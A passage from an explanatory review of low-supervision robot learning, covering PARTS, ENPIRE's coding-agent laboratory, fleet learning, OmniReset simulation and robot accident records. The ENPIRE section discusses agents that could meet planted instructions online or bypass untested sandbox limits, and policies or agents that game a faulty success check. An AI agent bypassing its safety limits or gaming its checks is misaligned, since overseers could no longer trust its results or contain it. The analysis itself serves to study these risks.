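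Poorly designed help can make learning worse. When the robot had path corrections but no recovery routine, it did worse than with no help, because the program sometimes guided it into places where it got stuck. On the drawer task, performance eventually fell when the corrections were left on permanently. The humanoid that learned to lean on its supporting ropes had a similar problem.

AutoSERL replaces the operator's joystick control, but people still labelled every attempt as a success or failure and chose the two recovery points on each demonstrated path. Liu and colleagues do not report who reset the scene.

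Newer research still involves human operators. *ReF-HIL*, published in September 2026, uses 20 demonstrations and human corrections on five physical tasks, and is designed to learn more from each correction.

### PARTS: practising only the steps that fail

A person often steps in at the same point in every attempt. Su and colleagues' system, PARTS, concentrates practice on those points. This matters for long tasks because the success rates of the steps multiply. A robot that opens an earbud case 90% of the time and seats each of two earbuds 50% of the time would complete the whole job in only 22.5% of attempts (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5). If every failure ends the attempt, the robot practises the second earbud in fewer than half of its attempts.

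In PARTS, people watch the VLA and identify the steps where it fails. For each step, they specify the starting conditions, what counts as success and which movements the robot may adjust. Coding agents (AI systems that write and test software) turn these specifications into programs that start the practice, check the result and, where possible, reset the scene. As in FIND, a small policy then learns a limited correction to the VLA's movements, but only for these steps.

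When sorting LEGO bricks, the VLA mainly failed to close the gripper far enough on small pieces. Correcting this with 17 minutes of practice raised the share of bricks sorted in time from 54% to 82%. On a cable task, success rose from 50% to 95% after 29 minutes. Placing two earbuds in their case and closing it was much harder. Su and colleagues report that success quadrupled, and their averages imply a rise from 10% to 40%, or from 2 to 8 successes in 20 attempts.

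Nobody steered the robot during this practice, but the physical task still required some human work. The robot could put a LEGO brick back on the table, but it could not pull a seated earbud out of its case or pick one up from the floor. A person also had to check the earbud labels, because an earbud resting on the case looks almost the same as one that is properly in.

With the same amount of robot practice, PARTS did better than RL tokens and Dong and colleagues' EXPO-FT, which ended up performing worse than the VLA it started from. However, Su and colleagues ran these methods without the human corrections that EXPO-FT normally uses. The comparison therefore supports practising individual steps when no operator is available, but it does not show that PARTS would beat a method with a good coach.

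### How quickly can a person step in?

Suppose an operator takes half a second to notice a problem and react. At ten commands a second, the arm carries out five more commands before the takeover begins, and a gripper moving at 10 cm per second travels another 5 cm. The operator can still stop an arm from drifting off course, but probably can't react in time to keep a pin from bending.

Some tasks are too fast for a person to take over. A Jenga attempt in HIL-SERL lasted at most two seconds, and Luo and colleagues considered takeovers impractical for it. The trained Ethernet policy is even faster, taking 66 steps, or about 1.3 seconds at the 50 commands a second used in Recap. The force limit in HIL-SERL can still act in time, because its controller can react within a few thousandths of a second.

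Liu and colleagues name fatigue and uneven reaction times as limits on human supervision but measure neither. Both could affect learning as well as safety. HIL-SERL gives takeovers extra weight and Recap marks them all as good, so a tired operator's poor corrections would strongly influence the policy. Amin and colleagues also note that interrupting the robot is disruptive and that even experts vary in how well they do it.

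Watching may get harder as the robot improves. If one attempt in 100 needs a takeover and each attempt takes a minute, the operator waits an average of 100 minutes between interventions, and their attention will probably slip at some point in that time. The takeover rate measures how much the operator steers, so a fall in it doesn't mean that someone can spend less time watching. FIND, for example, needed no takeovers, but a person still had to stay nearby for manual resets.

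Fewer takeovers make it easier for one person to supervise several robots. If an operator watched four arms and each independently needed steering 34.3% of the time, the average for HIL-SERL in Deng and colleagues' tests, at least two arms would need help at once about 42% of the time. At UniIntervene's average of 14.6%, this would fall to about 10%. The operator can steer only one arm at a time, so any others that need help must be able to stop safely by themselves.

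## ENPIRE: coding agents that run the robot laboratory

Even when takeovers become rare, someone still has to reset the scene, label the attempts and work out why training has stalled. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, June 2026), from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley, gives most of this work to coding agents. The agents first write the safety limits, the automatic reset and the success check for a task, with people correcting them. They then change the training code and test it on physical robots without human help.

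### A reset written as a program

Google's grasping robots got their resets from the shape of a bin, and Leave No Trace learned its resets through practice. In ENPIRE, a coding agent writes the reset as an ordinary program, using existing tools that find objects in an image, plan a path around obstacles and move the arms. One task is to insert a graphics card (GPU) into a slot on a computer motherboard. To prepare the next attempt, the program takes these steps:

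1. An image model outlines the motherboard and the slot in the camera picture, and the program locates the card.
2. The program combines the outlines with depth measurements, discards stray points and fits a three-dimensional box around the card.
3. A gripper closes on the card. The program reads the force at the gripper's motor to confirm that the card is in its grasp and not slipping.
4. The arm pulls the card out of the slot.
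5. A planner calculates a path free of collisions, and the robot passes the card between its arms and carries it to a waiting position.

The program can detect a failed step and try again. According to NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* project website, the system also records whether each reset succeeded.

The robot doesn't have to practise this reset, so it can spend all its learning time on the task. The card is easier to pull out than to put in. The program can also vary the starting position.

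However, the reset takes over part of the policy's job. In another task, inserting pins into 4 mm holes, the reset picks up a pin and holds it above the hole, so the policy practises only the insertion. This concentrates practice on the hardest part, as PARTS does, but the success rate then covers only the insertion.

A programmed reset also handles only the situations its author prepared for. For example, if the card slides under the motherboard, the cameras may not detect it, and a person has to find it.

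### A success check written as a program

People provide a few minutes of recorded successes and failures for the success check, and state how accurate and fast the check must be. The agent then writes a program that returns 1 or 0 for each attempt.

The check for the pin task combines three signals: whether the pin lines up with the hole in the picture, the height of the gripper, and the force on it. Force and height should help most on tasks like this one, which are hard to judge from FIND's before-and-after pictures.

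Another task is to thread the strap of a zip tie through its head. The program outlines both parts in images from two cameras, checks in each image whether the strap passes through the head, and combines the results. With a single camera, a strap lying in front of the head could look threaded. The agent cut the processing time to below 150 milliseconds, fast enough to use during an attempt.

### Eight stations and three coding agents

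The laboratory has eight identical stations, each with two arms, a computer and its own coding agent. For pin insertion, Xiao and colleagues told the agents to reach 50 successes in a row and let them choose the method. The agents could train a policy by imitation or reinforcement learning, or write control rules themselves. They shared their code through Git, a system for tracking changes to software, and copied ideas that worked at other stations.

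In one run, the agents tried 86 ideas in about three hours. The most useful change to the training code was to penalise the policy for straying from recorded examples, which added 10.8 percentage points. A chart on the project website shows an even larger gain, 12.5 points, from "re-evaluate", which apparently means testing an existing policy again. The chart averages the best result each agent has had so far, so a lucky test can raise the score even if the policy hasn't improved.

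Luck of this kind also makes research harder on hardware than in simulation. Xiao and colleagues compared three coding agents on Push-T, a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. In simulation, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 reached 95% success within about two hours, and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6 took about twice as long. On the physical robot, two of the three failed. Xiao and colleagues blame friction, robot movement and object movement, which vary between trials and between machines. An agent can therefore keep a worse program because that program happened to get easier trials.

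In an easier version of the physical task, a Codex agent that could view images directly first succeeded after 55 minutes. An agent that had to query a separate image model took 99 minutes. An agent that could do neither took 72 minutes, using logged numbers and its own image-processing code.

Using eight robot stations instead of one made the work a little over twice as fast but used more robot time in total. Push-T took about two hours instead of five, and pin insertion took about 40 minutes instead of more than an hour and a half. Total robot time rose from 5 to 16 robot-hours for Push-T and from about 1.5 to 5.3 for pin insertion. Robots in the larger fleet were also idle for a larger share of that time, because the agents spent longer reading each other's results. The amount of text the language models processed grew faster than the number of robots.

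### What does 99% success mean?

Xiao and colleagues report a success rate of 99% on several tasks, but they allow the robot eight tries. If each try succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − p)⁸

which reaches 99% when p is about 44%. A robot that failed more than half of its individual tries could therefore achieve the published figure.

Each retry starts from the scene the last failure left, so the tries are not independent. A policy that can correct a crooked pin may do better on its second try, but if the first try wedges the pin beside the hole, the next seven may all fail. The 99% figure therefore doesn't show the success rate of a single try, and it can't be compared with FIND's 71.9%, which counts every attempt separately.

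Xiao and colleagues argue that recovering from mistakes matters in real use, and for many jobs they are right. In a factory, it may not matter if a pin goes in only on the second push. But every failed push is another contact with the part. A robot that succeeds on 44% of tries would need about 2.3 tries per task on average, which is a lot for a delicate socket.

The target of 50 successes in a row is also less strict than it sounds if an agent can keep testing until it meets the target. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time would need about 240 attempts on average.

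### Limits on movement, force and software

ENPIRE limits the robot's positions and movements. If the robot exceeds these limits, the attempt counts as a failure and the reset begins. This protects the hardware and penalizes the policy for exceeding the limits.

The gripper also has a force limit. It closes until it reaches a set force, whatever the object's width, so it can hold a part that is slightly out of place. Xiao and colleagues say the same limit prevents damage during insertion, because a bad contact makes the robot stall instead of pushing harder.

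This works when the force passes through the object in the gripper. If two fingers each press on a card with 20 newtons and the friction coefficient is 0.5, the card slips once the arm pushes with more than 2 × 0.5 × 20 = 20 newtons. But if the gripper's body or the forearm hits the motherboard, the strength of the grip makes no difference. Xiao and colleagues don't describe a force limit like HIL-SERL's for the six joints that move each arm.

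The agents work under looser restrictions. They run commands without human approval and have unrestricted internet access, which they use to read research papers. Requiring approval for every command would make them depend on a person again. But a web page or downloaded package could contain harmful instructions or code. Because the agents merge one another's changes, a bad change at one station could reach all eight.

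Each agent works in a sandbox, a restricted software environment that covers a single code repository, and must send its hardware requests through a local server. The server accepts only a few commands, such as starting an attempt or returning the arms to their home position. Xiao and colleagues describe the reset, success check and safety limits as unchangeable in the second stage, but they report no test of whether an agent could alter or bypass them. The server runs on the same computer as the agent, so the separation between agent and motors depends on the sandbox. The gripper's force limit is also set by command, and a limit built into the motor controllers would be harder for faulty code to remove.

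It is unknown how well all this protected the robots, because the paper doesn't report how many parts broke, how many resets failed or how often people had to rescue a robot. It also doesn't report how many hours people spent helping in the first stage. The paper describes the fleet as unattended, but its acknowledgements thank five people for "fleet operation". The training system can also mix in movements recorded while a person steered the arm, but the paper doesn't report how much of this data each task used.

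### When the success check is wrong

Unattended learning depends heavily on the success check, because no one is there to notice a mistake. When the check marks an attempt as a success, it is most likely to be wrong early in training, when most attempts fail. Suppose it passes 5% of failures and rejects 5% of successes. If the policy succeeds 10% of the time, 100 attempts produce on average 9.5 correctly recognised successes and 4.5 false ones, so about a third of the "successes" the policy learns from are failures. Once the policy succeeds 90% of the time, that share falls below 1%.

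Random mistakes in the success check mainly slow learning down, but a check that passes the same kind of failure every time is worse. If a pin jammed beside the hole had the right height, force and appearance to pass, the policy could learn to jam pins, and its score would rise as it did. The agents would then keep the training changes that made jamming more frequent, and other stations might copy them. Extra robots would not average out the mistake if they all used the same check.

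If the check wrongly rejects 1% of successes, a perfect policy has only a 61% chance of passing 50 attempts in a row. The agent might then waste practice changing a policy that already works.

For the zip tie, Xiao and colleagues set aside labelled pictures to test the check and prevented the agent from training on them or changing how the score was calculated. But the agent could study its mistakes on those pictures while adjusting the program, so the final score on them is probably somewhat optimistic. People also made the recordings before practice began, so the recordings may not include every way a robot can fail while learning. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of the finished checks or any separate human scoring of the final policies.

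A modest amount of human review would help. If a person watched 59 randomly chosen "successes" and found no mistakes, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% were false. At 30 seconds each, this would take half an hour. The review would need repeating as the policy changed, because a new policy may fail in new ways.

### Ninety-six robots, with people resetting every scene

In the October 2026 study of 96 robots by Tsinghua University, AgiBot and Infinigence AI, people did the resets and labelled whether attempts succeeded. The robots practised without human takeovers and pooled their recordings to improve one shared policy, according to *Learning from Fleet Experience*. In ENPIRE, by contrast, each station could test a different idea.

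The policy learns by imitating successful attempts, without a critic, and failures determine which parts of those attempts it practises most. When a robot fails, the program takes about three seconds of camera images and joint positions from shortly before the end of the attempt. It searches the fleet's successful recordings for similar moments and selects the ten best matches, with an extra second on either side. The policy then trains on those passages more often. For example, if one robot drops the lid of a phone box, it can learn from other robots that placed the lid correctly from a similar position.

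With this selection and 16 robots packing phones, the policy's success rate in tests rose from 79.2% to 86.7%. When the researchers instead sampled evenly from all successful recordings, it fell from 79.2% to 64.2%.

Larger fleets did better with the same practice time per robot. The researchers tested each policy 120 times on two robots not used in training.

| Robots practising | Success at packing a phone |
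|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 79.2% |
| 4 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 92.5% |
| 64 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

With four or eight robots, practice made the policy worse, possibly because there were too few successful recordings to match the failures. Failures fell from six to two when the fleet grew from 64 to 96 robots, but this could be chance. Larger fleets collected more attempts in total, so the experiment doesn't show whether 16 robots would have done as well as 96 if they had six times as long to practise.

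The starting policy had already required a lot of human work. People first recorded demonstrations, then took over whenever a robot needed correcting. In 978 successful phone-packing recordings from that stage, a person was steering 58% of the time. The operators also varied in skill, with scores ranging from 5 to 19 when six of them each packed 20 phones by remote control.

During the 96-robot run, people labelled every attempt, reset the scenes and watched for danger. The fleet made 9,834 attempts in just under seven hours, not counting an hour when all the robots stopped for the operators' lunch. On average, only 65 robots were moving at once. Faults took up 1.3% of robot time, which leaves about 31%, or roughly 75 seconds per attempt, for resets, labelling, waiting for a person and other pauses.

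The robots saved a lot of time by not waiting for one another. The researchers replayed the recorded timings as if every robot had to finish an attempt before the policy could update. The fleet would have completed a third as many attempts, mainly because each round would have lasted as long as its slowest attempt or pause.

### How human work grows with the number of robots

The total human time in an experiment is roughly

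H = S + N · t · (k · m + f · r)

where S is the time spent setting up the task, N the number of robots and t the hours each one runs. Each robot makes k attempts an hour, and each attempt takes m of a person's time. Faults occur f times per robot-hour, and each takes r to fix.

In the 96-robot study, m includes a label and a reset for every attempt, so human work grows in proportion to the fleet. The paper doesn't give the number of operators. If each label and reset together took 20 seconds, the fleet's 24 attempts a minute would have kept eight people fully occupied, for a total of about 55 hours. With this method, a larger fleet needs more people for resets but not for steering.

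ENPIRE aims to bring m close to zero by increasing S, which is worthwhile only if enough attempts follow. If an automatic reset and success check took 40 hours of human work to develop and saved 20 seconds of it per attempt, it would take 7,200 attempts to recover the development time. A fleet like the one packing phones would make that many attempts in five hours, while a single robot making one attempt a minute would need 120 hours.

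A large fleet may need frequent human help even if its automatic resets rarely fail. If 1% of resets fail and each robot makes one attempt a minute, eight robots need a person every 12.5 minutes on average, and 96 robots need one about every minute. For eight robots to average less than one rescue over a ten-hour night, fewer than one reset in 4,800 could fail.

Their experiments were also too short to provide strong evidence about whether the robots can run overnight without staff. The 96-robot fleet had a fault every 22 minutes on average. At the same rate per robot, eight robots would have a fault about every four hours, and a 40-minute run would have an 86% chance of finishing without one. ENPIRE's arms are different machines, so their fault rate may be higher or lower. Software can restart a crashed program, as it did in the 96-robot study, but a person still has to repair broken hardware.

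The set-up time S grows with the number of tasks, not the number of robots. The agents can carry over some of what they learn from one task to another. Xiao and colleagues gave the agents a written summary of the pin-insertion work, which the agents used to reach a high success rate on the graphics card task. The summary described how to train a policy, but the graphics card task still needed its own reset.

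## OmniReset: moving the attempts into a simulator

In ENPIRE, each new task needed its own reset program, and a person still had to repair whatever broke. A simulator avoids both problems, because it resets any scene automatically and a simulated arm that slams into the table needs no repair. It can also run thousands of robots at once. If 64,000 simulated arms each make one 20-second attempt, they gather nearly 15 days of practice. On hardware, the plug's 40-second manual resets for that many attempts would take about 711 hours of human work.

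OmniReset also uses the simulator to start attempts in situations that a person would find very hard to set up by hand. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) started many attempts in the middle of a task or just before its end. Their simulated arm learned to insert a peg, screw a leg into a table and fit a drawer into its box without demonstrations.

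### Starting in the middle of the task

Suppose that inserting a peg takes four steps (reaching, grasping, carrying and inserting) and that an untrained policy has a 10% chance of getting each one right. It succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts if it starts from the beginning, but once in ten if the peg is already at the mouth of the hole. Once the critic has learned that this position is valuable, an attempt that starts with the peg in the gripper only has to bring the peg there, so learning spreads backwards from the goal.

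VaPRL used the same principle, but it chose each starting point to match the robot's current skill. This is a curriculum, a planned progression from easy to hard. Other methods take their starting points from demonstrations. OmniReset has no curriculum of this kind and draws at random from four sets of starting situations throughout training:

- **Reaching:** the object lies on the table and the gripper is somewhere else in the workspace.
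- **Near the object:** the gripper is at or close to a possible grasp, either open or closed.
- **Grasped:** the gripper holds the object at a random point in the air.
- **Near the goal:** the object is at or close to its final position, with the gripper beside it.

A person specifies only which object to move, where it should end up and where the robot may work. The program then calculates 1,000 ways to grasp the object. To create situations near the goal, it puts the object in its final position and dislodges it with small random forces. This might leave a peg partway out of its hole. The program briefly simulates each situation and discards any that are physically impossible.

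The program does all this before training and keeps the results in the graphics processor's memory. Resets take some computing even in a simulator, and Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* lists them among the things that often limit training speed.

The reward is the same for every task. In simplified form, it is

r = success + 0.1 · (object near goal) + 0.1 · (gripper near object) − penalties

where success counts as 1 and each measure of nearness runs from 0 to 1. The penalties discourage large or jerky movements and unsafe states. On their project website, Yin and colleagues advertise "no reward shaping", but the two nearness terms are a mild form of it. The real saving is that nobody had to adjust them for each task.

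The reward doesn't specify how to do the task, and the robot found some methods of its own. It learned to flip the drawer over and push it into the box without holding it firmly. It also learned to press the table leg against the table to get a better grip before screwing it in.

### What the scale of training achieved

OmniReset needed a large number of simulated robots as well as varied starts. With fewer robots, the policy learned to finish the table-leg task from near the goal but not to do the whole task. Yin and colleagues suggest that large batches of attempts keep the policy from forgetting what it has learned while most starting situations still lead to failure. Narrowing the range of grasps also slowed learning and lowered the final success rate.

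The researchers compared OmniReset with three methods that learn partly from demonstrations, and gave each 100 recordings of OmniReset's finished policy. These methods made some progress on easy versions of the tasks, where the object always started within a 2 cm square. They rarely succeeded when the object could start anywhere in the workspace, whereas OmniReset reached high success rates on every task. This is good evidence that varied starting situations help, although 100 recordings cover only a small part of the workspace.

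The computing requirements were modest. The table gives them in GPU-hours, the number of graphics processors multiplied by the hours each one ran.

| Task | Learning the task | Adapting to the real arm's motors |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 32 | 8 |
| Screwing in a table leg | 64 | 96 |
| Fitting a drawer | 96 | 24 |

These policies receive the exact position of every object, which is not available on a real arm. Yin and colleagues therefore recorded 80,000 simulated attempts with realistic camera images and trained another policy to imitate them from the images alone. That took about 72 more GPU-hours, bringing the total for the peg to roughly 112. One round of Recap takes about 200 GPU-hours, though Recap retrains a much larger model.

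### On the real arm

Much of the performance was lost before the policy reached any hardware, as policies that used camera images succeeded only about half the time in simulation. On a real arm, a version trained on 10,000 recordings inserted the peg in 25% of attempts from a wide range of starting positions, compared with 4% for a policy trained to imitate 100 demonstrations. Yin and colleagues report that transfer to the real arm improved significantly with more recordings, even though results in simulation barely changed.

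OmniReset also reports longer tests on the peg, the table leg and the drawer, with 148 attempts over about 100 minutes. The arm could try again after a mistake, and if it stopped moving for two seconds, a program opened its gripper to free it. An attempt counted as a failure only if a person had to step in. As with ENPIRE's eight tries, this measures whether the robot eventually succeeds and gives little information about how many times the parts collided.

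The scoring also excluded attempts in which the arm pushed hard enough to tear loose the tabletop or the block with the hole, which Yin and colleagues had fixed to the table with adhesive strips. The exclusion is reasonable for judging skill, since these objects could not move in the simulator, but anyone interested in breakage would want to know how often the arm tore them loose.

### Closing the sim-to-real gap

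Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish between differences in the two environments and the resulting difference in performance,

G = |J_sim − J_real|

where J is the average total reward that the same policy earns in each. If the reward is 1 for success, a policy that succeeds 50% of the time in simulation and 25% on hardware has a gap of 0.25. A simulator can be wrong about many things without widening this gap, as long as the policy doesn't depend on them.

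Contact between objects is one of the main causes, because real materials deform, stick and slip in ways that simulators simplify to save computing time. Aljalbout and colleagues also list motors that respond late, batteries that lose voltage under load, and parts that wear or heat up. Safety systems add to the problem, because a policy trained without automatic stops may react badly to one. Some policies also exploit the simulator's errors, as the simulated Open Ant did when it slid along by jittering its feet.

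Engineers can reduce the gap by matching the simulator to the robot. Yin and colleagues loaded the manufacturer's calibration file for their arm, because small manufacturing differences between arms shift the gripper's position. They moved the real joints back and forth at a range of speeds and searched for the friction and delay settings that made the simulated joints follow the same paths. This cut the typical joint error from about 7 degrees to under 2. An uncorrected error of 2 degrees in one joint moves a gripper 80 cm away by 2.8 cm, so the policy still has to correct itself as it goes.

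A more accurate simulator can be harder to learn in. When training included the real arm's friction from the start, the policy explored poorly and often failed to learn. Yin and colleagues therefore first trained it with frictionless joints, then gradually added friction once it was succeeding.

OmniReset deliberately made the simulation differ from the real robot in other ways to protect the hardware. The simulated wrist could turn only half as far in each direction as the real one, which kept the policy away from positions that would trigger a safety stop. An invisible buffer around the simulated wrist camera discouraged movements that might have knocked the real camera against something.

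The remaining errors call for a different remedy, domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's properties between attempts. The policy then maximises

E_ξ[J(π, ξ)]

where π is the policy, ξ is one set of properties, such as masses and frictions, and E_ξ is the average over all the sets. In OmniReset, the robot's mass varied by 30% in either direction and the object weighed between 20 and 200 grams. The camera images used 920 lighting conditions and 957 surface textures. A movement that works at only one level of friction fails in most of these variations, so training discourages it. If the real robot's properties fall within the range, it is just one more variation.

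Randomisation cannot add an effect that the simulator leaves out. If the simulated plug is perfectly rigid, for example, its pins will never bend in training, whatever the mass and friction, so the policy cannot learn to account for bending.

A policy can also learn to adapt as it moves. A lecture from Stanford (2026) describes walking robots trained in two phases. A "teacher" policy learns with full information about the ground and the forces on the robot, which only a simulator can provide. A "student" then learns to imitate the teacher using only recent readings from the robot's own sensors. If a foot has just slipped, those readings contain signs that the floor is slippery.

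In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI trained a policy in a randomised simulation, then used it to turn a block in a physical robot hand. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), it widened the random variations automatically as the policy improved, and the hand learned to carry out the moves needed to solve the cube. Rifaki's *Sim-to-Real Transfer Reading List* includes both among ten key papers on the subject.

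### Walking transfers more easily than handling

Walking is the clearest success for simulation. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training thousands of simulated humanoids with different physical properties, which produced years of practice in a few hours. Figure then ran the same policy on ten physical robots without adjusting it for any of them. A controller running about 1,000 times a second corrected the force at each joint to make up for errors in how the simulator modeled the motors.

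Humanoids have since learned harder skills in simulation. In Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026), a simulated humanoid played soccer against recent versions of itself for 140 simulated years. It could barely walk for the first few months, but later learned to get up after falls, dribble and shield the ball. The company then transferred the policy to a physical robot. If the robot had done the early practice on hardware, it would have fallen a great many times.

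Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence offered an explanation in *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a Sequoia Capital interview recorded soon after his company released Recap. He said most of the difficulty with walking is in modelling the robot's own body, which engineers need to do only once, whereas for handling objects they have to model how every object responds.

OmniReset's failures fit this explanation. In simulation, the arm learned to turn a peg round by pushing it against the back of the hole, but small differences in contact often made this fail on the real arm. Flipping the drawer was also sensitive to small errors in control. Some of the robot's most inventive movements were among the hardest to transfer. Yin and colleagues trained several policies for each task and chose the one that performed best when they added random errors to its commands, which favours methods that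 tolerate small errors.

ENPIRE's agents had similar trouble, when two of the three that solved Push-T in simulation failed on the robot.

More recent results suggest that contact-rich handling is becoming easier to transfer from simulation to real robots. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R)* (2026) describes policies trained entirely in simulation that each ran for an hour on a real robot without help. The tasks included plugging and unplugging cables, moving test tubes, and routing a power cord around a refrigerator. These tasks are similar to the plug example, and cables are especially hard to model because they bend.

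World Labs does not report how many attempts each robot made in its hour. The method also needs some work on hardware, because the company builds the simulation from recordings of the real robot, the objects and demonstrations of the task. "Zero real-world training data" means that the policy did not train directly on those recordings.

### Will simulation or real practice prevail?

Researchers have argued for years about transferring skills from simulation to real robots. *Perspectives on Sim2Real Transfer for Robotics* summarises a 2020 workshop where twelve leading figures debated whether such transfer was viable and how much it mattered.

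In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Kyle Vedder predicts that robot models will follow the path of language models, with imitation on a very large scale followed by reinforcement learning. He expects the reinforcement learning to happen in a traditional simulator built from recordings of the real world. He argues that imitation alone leaves models unreliable, and that people cannot keep correcting robots by hand for every new task. Language models had comparable problems until developers added reinforcement learning, which now accounts for most of their training compute.

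A high score guarantees less for a robot practising with a simulated plug than for a language model practising arithmetic in software. The simulated plug only approximates a real one, whereas the language model is doing real arithmetic and a program can check its answers exactly.

Hausman and his colleague Tobi Springenberg argue that robots must learn from real experience, because simulators leave out problems that nobody has thought of. Springenberg gives an example from the box-folding robots trained with Recap. A new shipment of cardboard was badly perforated, so the flat sheets stuck together and the robot picked up two at once. A simulator written beforehand would have supplied the sheets one at a time, but the real robot encountered the problem and learned to separate the sheets and put one back.

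They predict that working robots will supply more and more of the training data. Hausman expects these robots to become the largest source of data, ahead of the internet, and the data to have a negative cost because the robots will be doing paid work while they collect it.

Sergey Levine, who co-founded the same company and led the 2016 grasping experiment, takes a position between the two. In The Peterman Post's *Sergey Levine*, he argues that a model needs a foundation of real robot data to make good use of simulation and video. He compares the model to a trainee pilot, who can learn from a flight simulator because they already understand the physical world. He favours reinforcement learning on the robot's own experience to gain the last few percentage points of reliability.

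Part of the disagreement is about who discovers a new problem and who practises solving it. Suppose two sheets stick together once in every 1,000 attempts. With one robot making an attempt every minute, this would happen about every 17 hours, or 30 times in 500 hours. Once engineers know about the problem, they can put stuck sheets into thousands of simulated attempts at once. But a real robot, or somebody watching one, probably has to find it first. A fleet of 96 robots would encounter it about every ten minutes, which makes real practice more attractive to a company with many working robots.

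The evidence so far favours Vedder for walking, where most training already happens in simulation. For handling, the strongest published success rates still come from practice on hardware. HIL-SERL's policies succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each task, compared with OmniReset's 25% on the peg, though HIL-SERL had a human coach and OmniReset was tested from a wide range of starting positions. World Labs' hour-long runs are the best evidence that simulation can catch up. They are clearer evidence for training in a simulator than for using reinforcement learning there, because the company does not specify how its policies learned.

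None of these studies trained a policy both ways on the same task with the same amount of human work. Such a comparison would have to count the hours spent building the simulation and resetting the robot.

### The attempts that still need a robot

Even if Vedder is right, engineers will still have to run the real robot to take measurements. Yin and colleagues needed recordings of the arm's joints to set the simulated friction. World Labs goes further and plays the same sequence of commands on the real and simulated robots, then compares how the objects move. These runs involve no exploration, so they should be much gentler on the robot than learning from scratch, but engineers may have to repeat them after a repair or when they add a new object.

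The finished policy also needs testing on hardware. For a task in which two arms pass a cube between them, World Labs tested each version of its policies 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times on the real robot. Versions that did better in simulation also did better on hardware. Developers can therefore discard weak versions without running them on a robot, even if the simulated success rates differ somewhat from the real ones.

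However, the final test must still happen on the real robot. Confirming a failure rate below 1% takes hundreds of attempts, with a reset after each one.

Some learning will probably continue after that. Aljalbout and colleagues' recipe for sim-to-real transfer ends with testing the policy on the robot, correcting the simulator and training again. Physical Intelligence would let the robot learn directly from its work. Springenberg says 30 to 50 attempts with human corrections were enough to stop the espresso robot from pressing down on the coffee so hard that it almost lifted itself off the table.

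On either view, having a robot learn from scratch in somebody's home is unattractive. Levine told Imbue in 2023 that a robot learning to wash dishes this way would probably break the window, then the dishes, then itself.

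## Safety rules and accident records: the person who resets the scene

Simulation keeps people away from most attempts, but on a real robot someone still has to free a stuck plug or retrieve a dropped cube. Each manual reset can bring that person within reach of a machine controlled by a policy that is still being trained. Factory workers doing similar jobs, such as clearing a jam, account for many of the known deaths involving robots.

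### How often does somebody reach in?

In its six-hour run, FIND needed 30 manual resets instead of 456. If every reset were equally dangerous, this would have cut the risk of injury from resets by 93%.

The real reduction is probably smaller. The expected number of injuries is

N · q

where N is the number of entries and q is the chance that one entry leads to an injury. Reducing N from 456 to 30 helps only if q doesn't rise by a factor of 15, and it may well rise somewhat, because people tend to be less careful with a job they do rarely. Suppose somebody who resets the scene after every attempt forgets to stop the arm once in 1,000 entries, while somebody who steps in every 12 minutes forgets once in 100. The first person would make 0.46 unprotected entries per run on average and the second 0.30, so the risk would fall by only a third. These error rates are invented, but they show how quickly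 a lapse in attention can use up the benefit.

The resets that remain may also take longer. *Practice Is Not Free* recorded 8.8 seconds per reset. At that rate, 456 resets would keep a person within reach of the arm for 67 minutes, and 30 resets would take 4 minutes. If each of those 30 took as long as the 130-second repair in that experiment, they would take 65 minutes.

Another danger is that an arm can be still without being switched off. FIND's arm pauses while a model judges each attempt, and in ENPIRE a coding agent can start the next attempt at any time. A person looking at the arm can't tell whether it is off or about to move.

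Small risks also add up in a large fleet. People reset the scene for all 9,834 attempts in the 96-robot study's one-day run. If every reset brought a person within a robot's reach, and one entry in a million led to an injury, 250 such days would produce about 2.5 injuries on average.

### What the victims were doing

The most detailed count of deaths comes from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a national census of workplace deaths and found 41 that involved robots. In 32 of these deaths, the robot struck the person while moving under its own power. Most of the robots were fixed in place.

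Maintenance appears in the records of 24 of the 41 cases. The work is described in 17 of them, and in 12 of those 17 the victim was unjamming the machine, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. These jobs resemble a manual reset because in both, the automatic cycle has paused and a person reaches in to correct something that has gone out of place.

In several investigated accidents, the machine then started again. One worker was removing debris from an automatic forklift when it reactivated and crushed them. Another was on top of a robot, looking for tools left there after maintenance, when the moulding machine began its next cycle. In a third case, somebody accidentally tripped a light sensor, which set a robotic platform moving. In 1984, a worker entered a robot's enclosure without shutting off the power, and the arm struck them.

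The descriptions of the other 17 deaths are short, especially in the early years, and may leave out what the person was doing, so some of these deaths may also have happened outside normal running. Layne also doesn't know how often workers entered these machines safely, so we can't calculate the risk per entry from the figures. Factory robots usually run behind fences, and maintenance is one of the few times anyone is near them. The deaths are therefore good evidence of how people get hurt, but not of how dangerous one reset is on a laboratory arm, which is usually much smaller.

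Fatal robot accidents have continued since 2017. *Accident Search Results*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, includes the death of a worker crushed by a robot arm in February 2024. A search for "robot" also returns deaths that a robot did not cause, including one from natural causes, so the number of results is not a usable count of deaths caused by robots.

### Cuts, bruises and strained backs

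Most robot injuries are much less serious. Of the 1,076 claims in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), 85% involved only medical care or at most seven days off work. Open wounds and bruises were the most common injuries. But six people could never work again, and one claim involved a death.

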